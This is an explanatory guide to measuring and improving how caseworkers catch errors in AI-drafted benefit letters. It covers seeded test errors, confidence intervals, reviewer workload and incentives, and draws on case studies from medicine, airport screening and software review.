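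These results show how well the checker matches a physician, but the study didn't test whether clinicians catch more errors with it. The physician also found errors in 57 of the 100 messages. If only 5% of drafts were wrong, a larger share of the flags would be false. At the office, a checker that flagged 58% of wrong letters and 5% of correct ones would produce about 290 justified flags and 475 false ones a month. Staff who see mostly false alarms soon start dismissing them, as clinicians do with prescribing alerts.

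The opposite danger is that caseworkers look only where the checker tells them to. In the eye-tracking study of mammography, working with the AI cut the share of unflagged cancers that readers found by nearly half. If h is the share of errors that the checker flags, a is the share of flagged errors that caseworkers catch, and b is the share of unflagged errors they catch, then

**catch rate = h × a + (1 − h) × b**

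Suppose the checker flags 58% of errors and caseworkers catch 80% of those. If they still catch 45% of the unflagged errors, they catch about 65% of all errors. If their catch rate on unflagged errors falls by the same proportion as in the mammography study, to about 25%, they catch 57% overall. Even if they stopped looking for unflagged errors, they would catch about 46% overall, slightly more than the original 45%. But more of the errors they missed would be of kinds the checker can't recognise, so the same fault could recur in hundreds of letters.

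A cheaper checker could flag passages where the drafting model's confidence is low. Xu and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide on their questions, because the model they tested was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Using a different model for the check may help, although two models can make the same mistake.

The office can limit the harm by showing the flags only after the caseworker has answered the required questions, and by placing each flag next to the evidence that contradicts the draft. A screen with no flags should not label the letter as safe.

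### A second caseworker

If two people each have a 45% chance of catching an error and their chances are independent, both miss it about 30% of the time (55% × 55%), so at least one catches it about 70% of the time.

Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since they have had the same training and see the same screen. If d is the first reviewer's catch rate and c is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches, then

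**catch rate of the pair = d + (1 − d) × c**

If the second reviewer catches 20% of the errors the first one missed (c = 20%), the pair catches 56% of all errors. The second reviewer could still catch 45% of all errors alone, because most of those would be errors the first reviewer also catches.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Escaped errors a month | Cost per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
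| One | 45% | 280 | – |
| Two, independent | 70% | About 160 | About €240 |
| Two, similar blind spots | 56% | About 226 | About €545 |

The costs assume that the second caseworker reads all 9,800 letters that go through the gate, at €3 each. The first reviewer costs about €133 for each error caught. A second reviewer also wrongly stops some correct letters. If either reviewer can stop a letter, and each stops 2% of correct letters at random, the combined false rejection rate is almost 4%.

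Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check high-risk medicines, but a systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that this leads to fewer errors than a single check. Most of the studies comparing the two did not define an independent check or measure how often nurses made one. In the paper's own data, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but the double-checked prescriptions may have differed in other ways.

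The second check is often not independent. A nurse who hears her colleague say "five milligrams" before she looks at the label already has an answer in mind. According to the review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a record of a completed check doesn't necessarily mean that both nurses verified the details independently. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague made nurses less likely to follow the double-checking procedure. Some also thought there was little risk or little need to double-check.

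Two people can both miss even a huge error. In April 2024, Citigroup credited $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. The employee handling the payment and the person assigned to check it both missed the mistake. A third employee noticed it about 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, and the bank reversed the credit before any money left. An automatic upper limit on payments could have stopped the error at once.

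Skitka and colleagues found in a later simulator experiment that two people working together were no better than one at avoiding automation bias. To get more from a second caseworker, the office should hide the first one's answers and name until the second has finished. It could also have one check the letter against the file and the other calculate the amount without seeing the letter. At these prices, it should reserve the second check for refusals and large debts.

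### Training and accountability

Teaching people about automation bias seems to help with some errors more than others. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment with pairs, training some participants on the bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) but not errors of omission (missing a problem that the aid didn't report).

More recent evidence is not encouraging. The 20-hour AI course described earlier didn't fully protect physicians from wrong suggestions. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which intervening while clinicians were deciding improved diagnosis more than teaching them about their biases beforehand.

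Training is likely to be more useful if it uses examples of errors from the office's own letters. A caseworker who has seen real examples of a wrong start date knows where to look for the same error in other letters. The examples go out of date when the office changes its AI model, because the new model may make different mistakes.

Holding people accountable can also reduce automation bias. In another simulator experiment, Skitka and colleagues found fewer such errors among participants who expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. At the housing office, someone would regularly check a sample of each caseworker's approvals and discuss the results with her. Putting her name on the letter isn't enough if nobody looks for errors until a claimant complains. Asking only how many letters she approved isn't enough either, because it makes her accountable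 for speed.

Accountability can also make people too cautious. A caseworker who expects punishment for every missed error, but not for needless delays, has a reason to reject correct drafts. The review should therefore include some letters she rejected or changed.

### A repayment letter with one wrong figure

Mr Kovar's allowance should have fallen by €81 a month when he started a job, but the office kept paying the old amount until the end of August. His employer's letter gives the start date as 01/03/2026, meaning 1 March, but an AI that reads scanned documents entered it as 3 January. The benefits software therefore counted eight months of overpayments and calculated a debt of €648, when he owes €486 for six months.

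On the old screen, the caseworker sees the demand letter for €648 beside an AI-written summary saying that the employer has confirmed the start date. She can open the employer's letter in another tab. A box marked "I have reviewed this letter" and the "Approve" button appear below the summary. An automatic comparison finds no error because the demand letter and the benefits software both show €648.

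The new screen works differently:

1. The service checks the name, address and total against the case data. They match, so it accepts the draft for review but doesn't show the caseworker a green tick.
2. The screen shows the employer's letter and asks when the job started. It hides the draft, the AI's summary and the date in the case data. The caseworker chooses the month by name and enters 1 March.
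3. The service finds that her answer differs from the stored date and blocks approval. It then shows both dates, the line in the employer's letter, and the total that would follow from each date.
4. She corrects the date in the case file. The benefits software recalculates the debt, and the drafting program writes a new letter for €486.
5. The screen shows the new letter with the source of each figure beside it, including any later document that contradicts it. Flags from a second AI appear only now.
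6. Because she changed the amount, a colleague has to approve the letter. He answers the question about the start date without seeing her answer.

If the question takes 30 seconds, asking it once for each of the 150 repayment demands adds 75 minutes a month, plus the time for second checks. The caseworker could still misread the date as 3 January, as the AI did, particularly if she handles many letters from American employers. Her colleague might too. If a date can be read two ways, the service could require a payslip or a call to the employer.

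### How strong the evidence is

The ranking below is a judgement of how strong the evidence is for each measure, not how large its effect is. Mechanical checks come first because they don't depend on a reviewer's attention, and an office can test them directly by running them on letters that contain errors.

| Rank | Measure | Main evidence | Tested on AI-written drafts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical checks | A scan found invented references in over 100 papers after peer review | On finished papers, some probably written with AI |
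| 2 | Sources beside claims | Several experiments, including Kim and colleagues and *eTracer* | On AI answers and extracted facts, but not on letters |
| 3 | Flags from an AI | Better results in legal review and cancer screening, but more misses where the AI finds nothing | Chen and colleagues tested the checker on drafted replies, but not reviewers using it |
| 4 | Deciding first | Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice | No, on choices about meals |
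| 5 | Training and accountability | Simulator experiments with mixed results for training | No |
| 6 | Specific answers | Ghosh and colleagues found no clear benefit over asking nothing | Yes, with questions about the AI's plan |
| 7 | A second person | Insufficient evidence from medication checks | No |

The order of the last four is debatable. Asking reviewers for specific answers ranks low partly because few researchers have tested it. Questions about facts in a case file could work better than questions about an AI's plan. Double-checking ranks last, although hospitals have used it for decades. An independent second check may work well, but most studies comparing double-checking with a single check didn't establish whether the two checks were independent.

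## Measuring the catch rate and staffing the gate

The new review screen may help caseworkers catch more errors, or it may only slow them down. To find out, the office can put letters with known mistakes into the review queue and count how many the caseworkers stop. These mistakes are called *seeded errors*, or seeds for short.

### Making a seed

A seed should resemble the errors that actually reach caseworkers. If a program already rejects every draft whose allowance differs from the case data, caseworkers would immediately recognise a letter with €214 in place of €412 as a test. A copy of Mr Kovar's case, with its misread start date, works better. A test owner from outside the review team changes the name, address and figures so that nobody recognises the case. Each seed works only once, because caseworkers tell each other about the cases they see.

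The test owner can get ideas for seeded errors from complaints, appeals and caseworkers' own corrections. These sources only include errors that somebody noticed, so the seeds and the measured catch rate don't cover kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

Seeds also have to vary in severity. Suppose 60% of real errors are minor and caseworkers catch 35% of those, while the other 40% are serious and caseworkers catch 60%. The overall catch rate is 45%. If the test owner makes 80% of the seeds serious, caseworkers will catch 55% of the seeds. The office may still want many serious seeds to get a usable catch rate for refusals and debts, but it then has to weight the results by how common each severity is among real errors.

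Caseworkers will approve some of the seeds, and the service must not send them. The dispatch service therefore begins its release check with two more lines, which also apply to emergency releases:

```
if the seed list cannot be read: refuse
if the letter is on the seed list: refuse, and alert the test owner
```

The review service has no access to the seed list, so nothing on the screen can reveal which letters are seeds. A separate test program reads the list and the caseworkers' decisions. As soon as a caseworker approves or rejects a seed, the program notifies her that it was a test and removes the letter from her queue, so she has no reason to paste it into an email later. The morning reconciliation must also exclude seeds, or they will appear as approved letters that the contractor never posted. Before using this on the live system, the office should approve a seed on the test copy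 and confirm that the contractor's test account received nothing.

### Threat images in airport screening

Airports have tested baggage screeners in this way for more than two decades. *Threat image projection* (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see a threat, and the machine then shows whether it was a projection. It also alerts them when they miss a projection. Missing one harms nobody because the weapon isn't actually in the bag.

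The United States switched its system off after the attacks of September 2001. According to the Government Accountability Office, officials feared that screeners would mistake a projected weapon for a real one, causing delays and panic. The authorities began restoring the system in 2003 with a larger library of images. A housing office faces a milder version of the same problem if a caseworker sees a shocking error in a seed and phones the claimant, which is another reason to tell the caseworker immediately that the item is a seed.

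The best-supported use of TIP is measurement, but it has conditions. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling the data until the sample is large enough and using a large image library that represents the items screeners are supposed to find. It also recommends allowing for the difficulty of each image, because a gun is easier to recognise from the side than end-on. An office that compares two caseworkers has to check that they received equally difficult seeds.

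Seeding may also improve detection. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, volunteers searching simulated baggage missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback. This suggests that seeds could counteract the low-prevalence effect, though nobody seems to have shown this for people reading letters.

A checkpoint can fail despite a good TIP score, because TIP covers only the X-ray image. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators testing the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The office can test its whole process in the same way by occasionally submitting a badly scanned employer's letter and following it through the scanner, the drafting program, the automatic checks and the review.

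### How many seeds are enough

Suppose caseworkers catch 27 of the first 60 seeds. That is 45%, but a different 60 could easily have given 40% or 50%. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of this is chance. If caseworkers catch x of n seeds, then d̂ = x/n is the measured catch rate, and Wilson's formula gives the interval as

**[d̂ + z²/2n ± z√(d̂(1 − d̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

with z = 1.96. For 27 of 60 it runs from about 33% to 58%. The last column of the table applies each interval to the office's original 10,000 letters, with 500 errors and 98% coverage.

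| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Escaped errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% | About 180 to 370 |
| 27 of 60 | 45% | 33% to 58% | About 220 to 340 |
| 180 of 400 | 45% | 40% to 50% | About 255 to 305 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many seeds. At 100 seeds a month, the office would need four months to reach 400, and at €3 a letter, reading them would cost €1,200. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 45% to 55%, it would need about 390 seeds before the change and another 390 after it.

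The interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't correct for seeds that are too easy to catch, and it is too narrow if two or three people reviewed most of the seeds.

Twenty seeds are too few to judge one caseworker, because someone who caught 9 could be among the best in the office or among the worst.

### Consent, artificial seeds and raised prevalence

Caseworkers who discover by accident that their employer has been planting mistakes will understandably feel tricked. Before it starts, the office should tell them that it will plant mistakes, who will see the results and how long it will keep them. In some countries, including Germany, the works council has a say in technical systems that monitor staff. A sensible agreement would rule out using the results for discipline, at least until there are enough per person to be meaningful, and would give caseworkers their own scores privately.

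Announcing the test makes reviewers more careful, so the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate before the announcement. That is no reason to keep the test secret. If the office keeps seeding errors, some of the extra care will probably last, and the measured rate will describe how the office works now.

Seeds that look artificial are a more serious problem. Staff may learn that test cases have tidy files or never include handwritten notes, and then catch most of the seeds while missing most of the real errors. The office can check for this by asking experienced staff to pick out the seeds from a mixture of seeds and real errors. If they do clearly better than guessing, the seeds need to be more realistic.

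Adding 100 seeds to 10,000 letters raises the share of wrong drafts only from 5% to about 5.9%. If the drafts improved until only 50 a month were wrong, the same 100 seeds would triple the number of errors that caseworkers see. This would probably raise their catch rate, which is good for claimants, but the office could no longer use that rate to predict what would happen if it stopped seeding. Caseworkers might also start to assume that every mistake is a test. When a mistake is real, someone needs to check whether other letters contain it. The immediate message about seeds helps here too, because a caseworker who doesn't receive one knows that the error is real.

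### Reading approved letters again

Seeds measure how people respond to mistakes that the test owner invented. To check the result against real mistakes, the office can have an expert re-review a random sample of approved letters. The expert must not know that a colleague has approved them, so the office can mix them with drafts that nobody has reviewed.

In the running example, caseworkers approve about 9,400 drafts a month unchanged. Suppose an expert reads 100 of these each month, spending 20 minutes on each, and finds a material error in 9 of the 300 read over three months. That is 3%, or about 280 faulty letters a month, with an interval from about 150 to 530.

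To calculate the catch rate, the office also needs the number of errors caseworkers caught. They stop or change about 406 drafts a month. If the expert reads 100 of those and finds that 54 contained an error, caseworkers caught about 220 errors and made about 186 mistaken interventions. Those mistaken interventions affected about 2% of correct drafts, which is the false rejection rate. With 220 errors caught and 280 missed, the catch rate is 44%. Allowing for chance in the sample of approved letters, it could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

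The re-review estimate is less precise than the one from 400 seeds, but it comes from real errors. If caseworkers catch 75% of the seeds but re-review suggests they catch only 44% of real errors, the seeds are probably too easy.

The expert will miss errors too. If she finds only 60% of those in the approved letters, the true number is about 470, and the catch rate is 32%. Her queue should therefore include some seeds. She also cannot detect an error if the file itself is wrong, for example because the landlord never reported a rent increase.

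Re-review works best before the letters are sent. If the office draws the sample after dispatch, it has to correct every faulty letter the expert finds, including some that people have already acted on.

### Whether there is enough time

A low catch rate may mean that the caseworkers are short of time. Naito's constraint, **V × L ≤ C**, is a quick test of whether reviewing V letters at L minutes each fits within the reviewers' total time, C. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but nobody has measured how quickly missed errors increase as reviewers spend less time on each letter, and the right value of L is a judgement.

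Reviewing 10,000 letters a month at four minutes each takes 667 hours. If three caseworkers can each give 100 hours, they have 1.8 minutes per letter, enough to read a short letter once but not to open the file.

Naito divides the work on each item into identifying the kind of statement it contains, judging it, and responding to what the reviewer finds. Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the time spent responding. If responding takes another ten minutes for each of the 406 stopped or changed drafts, that adds 68 hours. Re-reading 100 approved letters adds 33 hours, and 100 seeds add about seven. The office then needs 775 hours, or nearly eight people.

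Hiring solves this if the volume is stable. Naito's main argument concerns places where it isn't, because anyone may submit. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once keeps up with it for only 2.6 years. Limits on submissions work for longer, and in 2026 arXiv began to allow each person only two a month. The argument doesn't cover the housing office, whose letters follow a caseload that it largely controls. But drafting now takes almost no effort, and a manager there can create the same growth by adding three new kinds of letter.

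### Holding back the drafting program

Without a limit, the drafting program goes on producing letters at night whether or not anyone has time to read them. The service layer can prevent this with a check before each draft:

```
may_draft(case, letter_type):
    waiting = review minutes reserved for letters in the queue
    available = reviewer minutes on the rota before the deadline
    if either figure is missing: refuse
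    if waiting + minutes(letter_type) > available:
        leave the case on the waiting list and alert the manager
    else:
        reserve the minutes and allow the draft
```

The service has to check for free reviewer time and reserve it in one transaction, or two programs could both reserve the last free hour. It should also keep some time back for letters with a legal deadline, so that a batch of routine notices can't use up the whole week's review time.

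With three caseworkers spending four minutes on each letter, this check would let through 4,500 letters a month. The other 5,500 cases would wait, and another 5,500 would join them the next month. Without the check, the same shortage of staff time would lead to 1.8-minute reviews. Holding back drafts doesn't add capacity, but it turns the shortage into a waiting list that the head of the office can see.

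She then has to reduce V or raise C. Moving the 4,000 appointment reminders to a fixed template leaves 6,000 letters, which need 400 hours of reading, so one more caseworker would cover the reading. Cutting L from four minutes to three would save another 100 hours, but she would need seeds to find out whether reviewers still catch as many errors.

### Paying for vigilance

Caseworkers who have time to check drafts also need a reason to do so, and that reason weakens as the drafts improve. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) summarises their argument and proves a more general version. In its model, a person can submit the AI's output unread, and effort helps only when the AI has made a mistake. If pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking rises without limit as the AI's error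 rate approaches zero.

The office's numbers show why. Suppose a proper check costs a caseworker c worth of effort, and the office pays a bonus b for every letter that turns out to be correct. Checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by p × d, the error rate times her catch rate. It is worth her while only if

**b > c / (p × d)**

With c at €0.50, p at 5% and d at 45%, the bonus has to be over €22 a letter. If the AI improves until 1% of drafts are wrong, the bonus has to be over €111 a letter, or about €1.1 million a month for 10,000 letters. Most of this money is paid for letters that would have been correct anyway.

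Paying the bonus for catching seeds avoids this problem, because the office decides how many seeds there are. If seeds make up 1% of the queue, the same calculation gives about €111 per catch. Only 45 catches a month would earn the bonus, so the total is about €5,000 however good the drafts become. The scheme depends on caseworkers being unable to tell seeds from real letters, and at €111 a catch, somebody will try to get the seed list. The scheme also has to deduct something for wrongly stopped letters, since otherwise the easiest way to earn the bonus is to stop everything.

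In another theoretical model, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), rewarding observable checking makes workers less inclined to pass on AI output unread, although the effect varies with their abilities. Most offices have no budget for bonuses of either kind, but they can count checking in appraisals and avoid praising whoever clears the most letters. The models also leave out that many caseworkers would check a refusal properly because someone might lose a home.

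### Programmers who could not keep up

Software companies have already run into the capacity problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its developers a "2x" mandate. AI-written pull requests grew to about 90% of the total, which itself reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

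The company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, and automated review replaced part of the human review. Approvals without comments roughly doubled. When people did review AI-written changes, the time from first human review to acceptance was about 20% longer.

The share of pull requests that the company accepted barely changed. According to the study, this is weak evidence about quality because the gate had become more lenient. Reverts, in which programmers undo a change after accepting it, are better evidence. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so a smaller share of changes ended in a revert. This is mildly reassuring, but someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and slow damage, such as code that nobody understands, may never lead to a revert. The company could have learned more by deliberately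 submitting some faulty changes to see whether reviewers caught them.

A wider comparison shows the same decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Undetected AI use could explain part of the second drop, but reviewers with too much to read would probably also review human-written code less thoroughly.

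### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that Amazon responded with an approval gate. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal Amazon briefing had described a "trend of incidents" linked to such changes.

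Amazon disputes most of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, by its account, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. It also says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off.

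Internal documents complicate that account. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version named AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

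NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a later form of this friction, Amazon's 90-day "code safety reset", in which engineers had to document changes to 335 critical systems and get two reviews before deployment. The accounts might be consistent if Amazon tightened review for critical systems but not for AI-assisted code as such. Amazon says it also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an earlier interruption at its cloud business.

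Whichever version is right, a rule that sends every AI-assisted change to senior engineers makes their time the C in Naito's constraint, and there are fewer of them. A rule based on how critical the system is sends them fewer changes and doesn't rely on engineers to admit that they used AI.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* summarises the interview. Brandwine prefers to limit what each agent can do and to hold the person who deployed it responsible. This is an experienced engineer's view, and he gives no catch rates to support it.

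In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline on what it expects of software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) explains that engineers should be measured by long-term outcomes. He calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed, though they have so far correlated well with results. The guideline doesn't settle who has to approve what, but its warning about targets applies equally to a housing office tempted to set a quota of letters per hour.

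### When to act

The office needs a target before it can call a catch rate too low. One reasonable standard is the error rate in letters that caseworkers write themselves, which the office can measure with the same blind re-review. If t is that rate and p is the share of AI drafts that are wrong, the reviewed AI letters are as good only when

**d ≥ 1 − t / p**

Suppose 1% of the letters caseworkers write themselves contain a material error. If 5% of AI drafts are wrong, caseworkers reviewing them would have to catch 80% of the errors to match that rate. If automatic checks first reduce the wrong drafts to 3.1%, reviewers need to catch only 68%. They caught 27 of 60 seeded errors, and the upper limit of the interval for that result is 58%. This is below both targets, so the office can act without testing another 340 seeded errors. If the interval includes the target, the office should keep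 testing.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. A slower service might justify a stricter or looser target, and refusals should have their own. The office should write the thresholds down before the results arrive, because a manager who has just paid for the drafting system will be inclined to accept a catch rate of 45%.

| Measured result | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A seed reaches the contractor | The release check has a fault | Stop all releases until the programmers have fixed it |
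| The whole interval is below the target, although caseworkers have four minutes a letter | The screen or the questions don't lead them to the error | **Redesign** the review and add automatic checks |
| The false rejection rate is above 5% | Caseworkers can't tell a fault from a matter of taste, or fear blame | **Redesign** the instructions and the appraisals |
| Caseworkers catch 20 points more of the seeds than of the real errors | The seeds are too easy | Replace the seeds and rely on re-review meanwhile |
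| The catch rate meets the target in quiet weeks and falls in busy ones | They run out of time | **More staff**, or fewer other duties |
| V × L exceeds C for two months and the office can't hire | The system drafts more than people can check | **Less volume**: hold back drafts and move simple letters to templates |
| One serious kind of error stays below 50% after a redesign | Checking it takes nearly as much work as writing the letter | **Withdraw** the AI drafts for that kind of letter |
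| Reviewed AI letters still contain more errors than the caseworkers' own after two redesigns | The drafts are too poor for review to rescue | **Withdraw** the AI drafts |
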